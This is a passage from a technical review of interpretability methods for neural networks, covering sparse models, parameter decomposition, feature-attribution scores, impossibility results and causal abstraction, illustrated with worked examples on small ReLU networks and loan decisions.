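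Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. The researchers doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones, and had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. As a first attempt to explain existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two at each layer. This brings back the problem of studying a substitute, since the readable circuit is in a different network from the one being explained.

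*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time in these models, but not in the ordinary model used for comparison.

### Dividing the weights of an ordinary network

Parameter decomposition leaves an ordinary network as it is and divides up its weights. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

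y1 = 2x1

y2 = 2x1 + 3x2

The layer can be divided by output, with one part that computes y1 and another that computes y2, or by input, with one part that adds 2x1 to both outputs and another that adds 3x2 to y2. Both divisions add up to the same layer. But for the input (5, 0), the division by output needs both parts, while the division by input needs only one, because 3x2 is zero. Parameter decomposition favours the division that needs fewer parts for each input.

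*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tested parameter decomposition on toy models whose mechanisms were already known. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a new version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method splits the original weights into a sum of simple parts, plus an extra component for whatever is left over. The goal is for each input to need as few parts as possible, and for the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other parts is removed.

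The words "any combination" matter because two parts can cancel out. If one adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly suggest that the network uses neither. Removing just one would reveal the mistake. During training, the method therefore searches for the removals, including partial ones, that damage the output most.

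Bushnaq and colleagues report that the parts are highly interpretable. In the attention layers, parts with a specific role typically spread across several heads. This suggests that whole heads may be the wrong units, though it doesn't refute the circuit for Mary and John, which is in a different model. The researchers also tested what they had learned by hand-editing some weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended.

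Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the computation graph, because a transcoder computes its results in a different form from the network it imitates. The parts they use instead are made of the network's own weights, so an explanation in terms of those parts describes the original network. They have shown this only for a model far smaller than Haiku. They also assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, and accept that a network that did not could not be divided into separate working parts.

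## Post-hoc attribution: explaining the outputs without the wiring

Circuit researchers look for the steps inside a network, but defenders of input attribution think many people who want an explanation don't need to know those steps. Someone refused a loan usually asks which facts about them made the difference, such as their income or a missed payment. This question is about the function the model computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. Anyone who can run the model can investigate this by changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output. They don't need the weights, so they can study a model whose owner keeps its internals secret, or one that isn't a neural network.

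United States law requires something close to this kind of explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the notices that lenders must send when they refuse an application. A notice lists the "principal reasons" for the refusal, which must reflect the real basis of the decision. One bank has proposed choosing these reasons by ranking the applicant's features using a version of the Shapley value, one of the scores explained below. Even a perfectly accurate attribution graph would be of little use in such a notice.

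The difficulty is that "made the difference" can mean several things, and each attribution method gives it a different precise meaning.

### Scoring the inputs of network A

Network A from the first section computes f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)). Its output for (3, 1) is 1. The examples below use (0, 0) as the baseline, the reference input representing the absence of both features. The network's output for the baseline is 0.

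The simplest scores start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. At (3, 1), raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and raising x2 by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, so the gradients are 1 and −1. Gradient times input then computes

score = value of the input × gradient for that input

This gives 3 × 1 = 3 for x1 and 1 × (−1) = −1 for x2. Each result measures how much the output would change if that input went to zero and its effect continued at the same rate. But in network A, the output reaches zero when x1 has fallen to 2 and stays there, so removing x1 lowers the output by only 1.

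Occlusion makes the change instead of extrapolating:

score = f(actual input) − f(same input with one feature at its baseline value)

For x1 this is f(3, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 0 = 1. For x2 it is f(3, 1) − f(3, 0) = 1 − 2 = −1. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature alone, so it can miss features that can substitute for each other. If a bank approves anyone with a high income or large savings, both features score zero for an applicant who has both, because removing either one doesn't change the decision.

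Shapley values deal with this by removing features in combination. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among its players. Applied to a model, the method starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and credits each feature with the change it produces. The result depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders:

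| Order | Change from x1 | Change from x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | f(3, 0) − f(0, 0) = 2 | f(3, 1) − f(3, 0) = −1 |
| x2 first | f(3, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 | f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 |

For n features, the general formula is

score for feature i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest are absent. The factor in the first brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

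Integrated gradients moves all the features at once, in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and adds up the effect of each along the way:

score = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient along the line

The inputs to network A are 3t and t at a fraction t of the way along the line. The value before the final ReLU is 3t − 1 − t, or 2t − 1, which is negative for the first half of the line. The gradients are therefore zero for the first half and (1, −1) for the second, so they average 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying these averages by the distances the inputs move, 3 and 1, gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5.

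Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values for this input only by coincidence. For a different input, (4, 1), whose output is 2, the Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5, whereas integrated gradients gives about 2.67 and −0.67. Both methods divide up the same difference from the baseline, but they split the parts that depend on both inputs differently.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum. It samples inputs z around the actual one, runs the model on them, and chooses a constant b and weights w that minimise

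average of [ f(z) − (b + w1 × z1 + w2 × z2) ]² + penalty for a complicated sum

Samples near the actual input usually count for more. If every sample is within 0.5 of (3, 1) on each input, network A computes exactly x1 − 1 − x2 for all of them, so without the penalty LIME finds weights of 1 and −1. These weights are rates of change, so they cannot be compared directly with contributions such as 1.5. If the samples are spread more widely, some have an output of zero and the weights shrink.

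The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of a score. Suppose 2 is a typical value for both inputs and the baseline is (2, 2). The Shapley values and integrated gradients for (3, 1) both become 0.5 and 0.5. The score for x2 is now positive because x2 is lower than usual, and a low x2 raises the output. Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines. Similarly, one missed payment counts against an applicant compared with someone who has missed none, but in their favour compared with someone who has missed three.

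### What the methods need and guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines two of the properties in the table below. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the model's output minus the model's output at the baseline. A method is linear if, for an additive model, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function.

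| Method | Access | Cost of one explanation | Choices that affect it | Sum of scores for network A at (3, 1) | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Gradients | One gradient calculation | None, though zero acts as a reference | 2 | Linear |
| Occlusion | Outputs | One extra run per feature | Baseline | 0 | Linear |
| LIME | Outputs | Often hundreds or thousands of runs | Size of neighbourhood, samples, penalty | No fixed meaning | Neither in general |
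| Shapley values | Outputs | Up to 2ⁿ runs for n features if exact | Baseline, samples if approximate | 1 | Complete and linear |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Tens to over a thousand gradient calculations | Baseline, number of steps | 1 | Complete and linear |

Computing exact Shapley values takes 128 runs for a model with seven features, which is easy, but more than a million for one with twenty. Most software therefore estimates the values from samples. The baseline may also be a whole dataset instead of a single input, but averaging over the dataset takes more computation.

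Outsiders can apply occlusion, LIME or Shapley values to a closed model if its owner lets them run it often enough. Gradients normally require access to the network itself. But apart from sampling error, the scores from all these methods depend on the function the model computes, not on how it computes it. This property is close to what researchers call implementation invariance.

### When the scores conflict

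The methods give different scores even for network A, and they also disagree in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used such methods in their work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when the methods disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, or in which direction, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

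Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on models trained on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. The methods were LIME; KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values; the plain gradient; gradient times input; integrated gradients; and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes had a negative rank correlation, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. For the news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. The results for photographs depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

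In a second study, 25 academics and practitioners each looked at five pairs of explanations for the criminal-records network and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of such cases and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date. In about another third, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 (86%) either followed a personal rule of thumb or didn't know what to do.

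A defender can reply that methods with different definitions ought to give different results. Krishna and colleagues' data fit this reply fairly well. On the two sets of tabular data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how fast the output changes, while the second also takes into account how far the input is from zero or another baseline. This split appeared even for logistic regression, which applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum, so anyone can read its weights. Much of the disagreement there must come from the definitions, since the methods have little room for error on such a simple model. However, the reply only helps people who know which definition suits their purpose, and they can't work that out from a method's publication date.

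*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that post-hoc explanation methods agree more. This could spare data scientists some confusion, but it changes the model to suit the explanations, and two methods that agree can both be misleading.

Explanations from a single method can also conflict. Suppose a lender's data includes annual salary and monthly take-home pay, which contain almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on salary, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on take-home pay. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change when the lender retrains, and a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of them. The lender can avoid this only by leaving the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when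 features are strongly correlated, and a computer has checked the proof. "Complete" here means that the ranking covers all the features, and does not refer to what the scores add up to. The result matters more to a regulator comparing successive versions of a model than to an applicant asking about the version used to refuse them.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An applicant who knows that a feature counted against them may want to know whether changing it would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, can fail to improve on guessing for such questions.

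Two invented models with a single feature show why. Model P outputs the feature's value. Model Q rises steeply and then falls:

| Feature value | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 (actual value) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

With only one feature, a complete method has to give it the whole difference from the baseline, 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. But raising the feature slightly from its actual value increases P's output and decreases Q's, so nobody can tell from the score whether the output will rise or fall. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because each feature in an additive model gets the same score it would get on its own.

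Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem in terms of a test that uses only the score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls near the input. For any complete and linear method, the test's lowest success rate across rising models plus its lowest success rate across falling models is at most 100%. Flipping a coin also gives a total of 100%, with 50% for each.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around its actual value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range the question is about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple behaviour outside it, such as two straight pieces. ReLU networks of modest size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

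Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show that the scores fail for the networks people actually train. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the true effect on the output. They then checked whether the attribution scores revealed both which direction raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

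Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, as expected of methods that describe the model near the input. On images, every method was near chance, but the features were single pixels. People rarely ask what effect a single pixel had, so the image results are probably weak evidence of how well the methods pick out larger regions.

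Shapley values and integrated gradients divide up the difference between a model's output and its output at a baseline. Their best defence is that they were never meant to show which inputs to change. In network A, with the baseline (2, 2), x2 has a score of 0.5, yet raising x2 lowers the output. The score correctly describes the comparison with 2, but it is a misleading guide to changing x2. People do use the scores as such a guide, however. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival measure. But a model can have the same output at the baseline and at the actual input and still change sharply in between.

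*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because it only concerns complicated models. That description seems unfair, since models as simple as Q are enough to prove it. The paper also claims a more troubling result, that scoring features one at a time fails even for very simple functions when a single group of features is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features together, which is a sensible way to handle correlated features. A lender, for example, could score salary and take-home pay as one item.

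Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. Suppose the question is whether a network uses any of ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray. If the network's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs can detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this brute-force method soon becomes impractical.

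Counterfactual explanations, another post-hoc form, describe a change to the input that would have produced a different output. For network A at (3, 1), lowering x1 to 2 or raising x2 to 2 would reduce the output to zero. A refused applicant might learn that the bank would have approved a smaller loan. Barceló and colleagues' results for multilayer perceptrons show that finding the smallest such change can be hard. Knowing one change also doesn't reveal how much each feature contributed.

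### Important scores for irrelevant features

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to using Shapley values even to rank how much features mattered to a single prediction. They define relevance using the same guarantees that Izza and colleagues extract from decision trees, which are minimal sets of conditions that ensure the prediction. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

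A hypothetical alarm has three smoke detectors and a mute switch. It sounds if the mute is off and at least one detector is on. The mute and all three detectors are currently off, so the alarm is silent. Having all the detectors off guarantees silence whether or not the mute is on, so only the detectors are relevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva treat a feature as absent by averaging the output over all its possible values, each equally likely. The next table counts a sounding alarm as 1 and silence as 0, and shows how much fixing the mute as off adds to the average:

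| Detectors already fixed as off | Average with mute on or off | Average with mute off | Contribution of the mute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4375 | 0.875 | 0.4375 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mute is equally likely to come first, second, third or last in the order, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, about 0.27. The four scores must add up to 0 − 0.4375, which leaves about −0.23 for each detector. The irrelevant mute switch therefore has the largest score in absolute terms. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue from a decision tree with the same pattern of relevance, in which three of four features are needed to guarantee the prediction and the fourth plays no part. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes/no functions with any number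 of features.

Defenders have a reasonable answer for the alarm example. The mute's positive score correctly reflects that being off makes the alarm more likely to sound. Since this worked against the silence, someone who kept the signs and listed only the features that contributed to the silence would name the three detectors. The score also depends on treating "on" and "off" as equally likely. If the mute is on only 1% of the time, its score drops to about 0.005. Neither point fully answers the objection, because Huang and Marques-Silva also find relevant features with a Shapley value of exactly zero, which has no sign.

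The standard of relevance is open to question. A guarantee must hold for every possible combination of the other features' values, including combinations that never occur, so a feature can count as relevant because of an applicant who could not exist. Someone who wants to know what usually matters may prefer an average. The dispute is partly over whether an explanation should list the features that guaranteed the output or those that moved it away from its average.

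The critics no longer reject Shapley values altogether. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that the fault lies in how the usual scores apply Shapley's idea to a model, and they propose new scores that avoid it. To see how a new definition could help, suppose that v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. Shapley's formula then gives each smoke detector 1/3 and the mute switch 0. The new scores are likely to take more computing time. Huang and Marques-Silva had argued that scores that respect relevance would probably be slow to compute exactly, even for restricted kinds of model where ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute.

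They also compared the estimates from SHAP, the standard software for estimating Shapley values, with exact values for models small enough to allow the computation. SHAP's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact ranking. An applicant could therefore receive a poor estimate of a score that, even if exact, would not be an answer to the applicant's question.

### Surrogates and smoothed gradients

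The copies that Rudin criticises are surrogates for a whole model, whereas LIME builds a surrogate for the area around a single input. A weighted sum may be too simple even for that area. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) studied graph neural networks, including some whose input was a set of papers linked by citations. In networks with more than one graph layer, the effects of different links don't simply add up, so one score per link can't describe them. On the paper's measure, a surrogate that allowed for combined effects was up to a thousand times more faithful than earlier methods.

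Gradient maps of photographs have the opposite problem. They follow the network closely but look like noise, with bright and dark pixels scattered over the picture. SmoothGrad and similar methods make the maps easier to read. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that the apparent noise reflects the network itself, because the slope of a ReLU network's output changes abruptly and the network sometimes relies on individual pixels. A smoothed map is therefore an accurate gradient map of a different, smoother network, which nobody has trained or tested.

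They measure how grainy a map is by its expected frequency, which is higher when brightness changes over short distances:

expected frequency = sum over frequencies of (frequency × share of the map's power at that frequency)

Their stand-in for lost faithfulness is the explanation gap, the difference between a method's expected frequency and that of the plain gradient. These are the results for a network trained on a small subset of ImageNet, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000:

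| Method | Expected frequency | Explanation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 |

GradCAM builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network. It had the largest gap of the methods tested on two larger networks trained on the full ImageNet collection. This fits the claim that making the picture smoother makes it less faithful.

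The gap is a limited measure of faithfulness, though. It compares only how grainy two maps are, so a map that highlighted the wrong pixels but was equally grainy would have no gap. The plain gradient also gets a perfect score by definition. That is fair for questions about tiny changes to the image, but which region made the network answer "dog" is a question about larger changes, for which the plain gradient can be a poor guide.

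Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried changing the network instead of the map. They replaced each ReLU with a function that bends gradually:

softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^(βx)) / β

A smaller β makes the bend gentler. With β at 0.9, the expected frequency of the plain gradient fell from 0.390 to 0.202. This was lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network, and there was no gap. Someone designing a new system could therefore get simpler gradient maps without smoothing them afterwards. Someone with a ReLU network already in use still has to choose between a grainy map and a smoothed one.

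## Whether networks with identical outputs need different explanations

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. Defenders of attribution think one explanation will do for both networks, while people who explain networks by their structure think each needs its own. Network A from the first section has a twin, called network B from here on, that makes the disagreement concrete:

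A: output = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B: output = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Network A subtracts 1 after the ReLU on the x1 branch, and network B subtracts it before. The proof that they always agree has two cases:

- If x1 is at least 1, then ReLU(x1) − 1 and ReLU(x1 − 1) both equal x1 − 1. The remaining steps are the same, so the outputs are too.
- If x1 is less than 1, then ReLU(x1) − 1 is negative. Subtracting ReLU(x2), which is never negative, keeps it negative, so A outputs 0. In B, ReLU(x1 − 1) is 0, and subtracting ReLU(x2) leaves zero or less, so B outputs 0 as well.

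The values inside the networks do differ:

| Input (x1, x2) | A: ReLU(x1) | B: ReLU(x1 − 1) | A: before the final ReLU | B: before the final ReLU | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 5) | 0 | 0 | −6 | −5 | 0 |

Suppose x1 is a loan applicant's income and 1 is the minimum the bank accepts. The node on A's x1 branch represents income, while B's represents income above the minimum. A's node has different values for an applicant just below the minimum and one far below it, but B's node is zero for both. Comparing the two networks' outputs could not reveal this difference.

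### One function, one set of scores

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this pair of networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to illustrate a requirement they call implementation invariance. If two networks have equal outputs for all inputs, an attribution method must give them identical scores. Their main reason is that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features, and how the network works isn't part of that definition.

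Those who require the same explanation for networks with identical outputs also have a practical reason. A network often has more adjustable weights than it needs, so different weights can produce exactly the same function, and the weights that training arrives at may depend on the random starting weights. Without the requirement, a bank that trained the same function twice could give a refused applicant different reasons just because the starting weights differed. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that scores that break the requirement may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure instead of its decisions.

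Shapley values and integrated gradients both give the same scores to networks with identical outputs, but the two methods can disagree with each other. For a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, x1 and x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credits x1 with the whole output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, admit that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

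DeepLIFT, an attribution method from Shrikumar and colleagues, breaks the requirement. Its rescale rule compares the actual run with the baseline run and gives each ReLU a multiplier:

multiplier = change in the ReLU's output ÷ change in its input

A feature's score is the change in that feature times all the multipliers and weights on the way to the output. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the ReLU on x2 has a multiplier of 1 in both networks. The other steps differ:

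| Step | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU on the x1 branch | Input rises by 3, output by 3: multiplier 1 | Input rises by 3, output by 2: multiplier 2/3 |
| Final ReLU | Input rises by 2, output by 1: multiplier 1/2 | Input rises by 1, output by 1: multiplier 1 |
| Score for x1 | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Score for x2 | 1 × (−1) × 1/2 = −0.5 | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |

Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Multiplying the ordinary gradients of a calculation's steps gives the gradient of the whole function, however the function is divided into steps. Ratios of large changes don't generally have this property, which is why DeepLIFT's scores depend on where the network subtracts the 1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that layer-wise relevance propagation, which also passes scores backwards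 through the layers, breaks implementation invariance too.

### Same outputs, different steps

Anyone who wants to know how a network produces its output will expect different explanations for A and B. The difference can also affect how the networks behave after further training. Suppose that this training adds 1 to the value entering the final ReLU. For the input (0, 0), A's output stays at 0 and B's rises to 1. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the networks' outputs before the change, because they were identical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists the effects of further training among the things people want an explanation to predict.

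This doesn't justify DeepLIFT's different scores for A and B, though, because someone who sees a 2 instead of a 1.5 can't tell that B subtracts the 1 earlier. Implementation invariance seems like the right requirement for scores that divide the credit among the inputs, but not for every kind of explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish behavioural faithfulness (same outputs) from explanatory faithfulness (same steps). The rule "find how far x1 exceeds 1, subtract x2 if x2 is positive, and report zero if the result is negative" is behaviourally faithful to both networks. But for (3, 1) it gives a first intermediate value of 2, which matches B and not A.

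Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure explanatory faithfulness against what they call the "ur-explanation", an idealised account of a model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue that each model has only one. Even if they are right, researchers still have to work out which values inside a network correspond to which steps of a proposed explanation. That is easy for A and B, but in a trained network several correspondences may pass the usual tests.

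### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of what it takes for a high-level algorithm to correspond to a network. The algorithm has a few variables that people can understand, while the network has many nodes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out the standard definition, in which a match assigns each variable its own group of nodes, possibly leaving some nodes over, and a rule for translating those nodes' values into the variable's value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect, after translation, as making the matching change in the network.

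Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, "first pair matches" and "second pair matches", and compares them. Geiger and colleagues build a small ReLU network for the task, with objects coded as numbers. Its first two hidden nodes compute

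h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

Nodes h1 and h2 are both zero if the first two objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. Together, the nodes correspond to "first pair matches", and the translation rule is to check whether h1 equals h2. Two more nodes do the same for the second pair.

We can test whether the network matches the algorithm by running it on (0, 0, 1, 1), where both pairs match and the answer is yes. We then replace h1 and h2 with their values from an input that starts with 0, 1. In the algorithm, this changes "first pair matches" from true to false, so the answer should become no. The network's answer also changes to no. The share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

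Swap accuracy can't distinguish an algorithm that stores "income" from one that stores "income above the minimum" on either A or B. In each network, the node on the x1 branch depends only on x1, so swapping its value has the same effect as changing x1. The two networks agree on every input, so they also agree after every such swap, and both algorithms score 100% on both networks. The full definition of causal abstraction is stricter, because the translation must also recover the variable's value from the node's value. "Income" isn't an abstraction of B's node, which holds 0 whether x1 is 0.2 or 0.8. But "income above the minimum" is an abstraction of A's node, because ReLU(x1) determines it, so even the full definition allows B's algorithm as a description of A.

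Trained networks rarely have variables that line up with groups of neurons. When Geiger and other researchers trained a network on the pairs puzzle, they found no such groups, but they found the two variables after rotating a layer's values. Rotating means replacing the neurons with the same number of weighted mixtures of them. A method called distributed alignment search uses training to look for the rotation with the highest swap accuracy.

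### How many explanations one network can have

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests like these identify a single explanation. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible subnetwork, or circuit, on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A neuron can often take more than one label. Suppose its value is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The neuron computes OR if values of 1 and above count as "true", and AND if only 2 does. Either label may work, depending on the rest of the circuit. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels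 each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "either input is 1, but not both" or "one input is 1 and the other is 0, in either order". Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 matches with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

They repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with two to five neurons in each hidden layer:

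| | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled circuits (median) | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect matches to algorithms (median) | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match.

These totals are inflated because they include near-duplicates. Two circuits count as different if one has a single extra connection, and two matches count as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The task is also very simple, since apart from some added noise the network has only four inputs to get right. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several gates at once, at least up to four gates. But even with near-duplicates removed, a single network still passed the test for two different algorithms.

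It isn't clear how far this applies to large models, where nobody can list every circuit. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its small final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies pre-trained language models from three families as they answer questions in ordinary language. It tests every subset of each group of neurons that a researcher might report as responsible for an answer. Alternative subsets that also worked were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is reassuring for some published circuits, but the search covers only alternatives inside the reported group.

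### When any matching is allowed

The definition of causal abstraction allows matchings more complex than a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without some limit on the matching, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, in the sense that researchers test in practice. The proof's main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same values in any layer, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm.

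The matching in such a case works like a codebook, and the network never has to compute the algorithm's variable. Each input leaves a unique pattern in a layer, so the pattern identifies the input, and the codebook lists the value that the variable should have for that input. After a swap, the codebook can supply a new pattern that the later layers will turn into the output the algorithm would give.

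Sutter and colleagues then checked whether training could find such matchings in practice. They used Pythia language models and sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a flexible non-linear matching, swap accuracy was near 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task, so most of that accuracy must have come from the matching. A flexible matching also scored over 80% on the pairs puzzle with an untrained network.

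Flexible matchings also removed apparent differences between layers. With rotations, the variables in the pairs puzzle were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, which suggests where the network uses them, but this difference disappeared with non-linear matchings. One other algorithm for the puzzle, which only copies the first object, stayed near 50% with every type of matching. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear matching was too small for it, so a proof that a matching exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it.

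### Restricting the matching

The obvious response is to allow only simple matchings, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiment, rotations came close to perfect swap accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. Geiger and colleagues suggest a reason for preferring linear matchings, which include rotations. If a weighted sum can extract a piece of information, later layers probably can too, so the network is more likely to use it.

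But some networks store information nonlinearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern and its identity in the pattern's direction. Researchers will miss such variables if they allow only linear matchings, and will find variables that aren't there if they allow any matching. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise and advise deciding case by case which matchings to allow.

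Work from 2026 suggests that even linear matchings are too permissive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, begin with an imaginary language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female and connects to nothing. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which the verb is plural if the number value is above zero:

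| State | Gender neuron | Number value | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| First sentence after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

A rotation can define a new variable as an equal mixture of the two values. The mixture is higher by 2 in the sentence about the woman, because of the gender neuron. Copying this higher mixture into the sentence about the man raises both of the original values by 1, which makes the verb plural. The model then appears to use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", although the gender neuron affects nothing.

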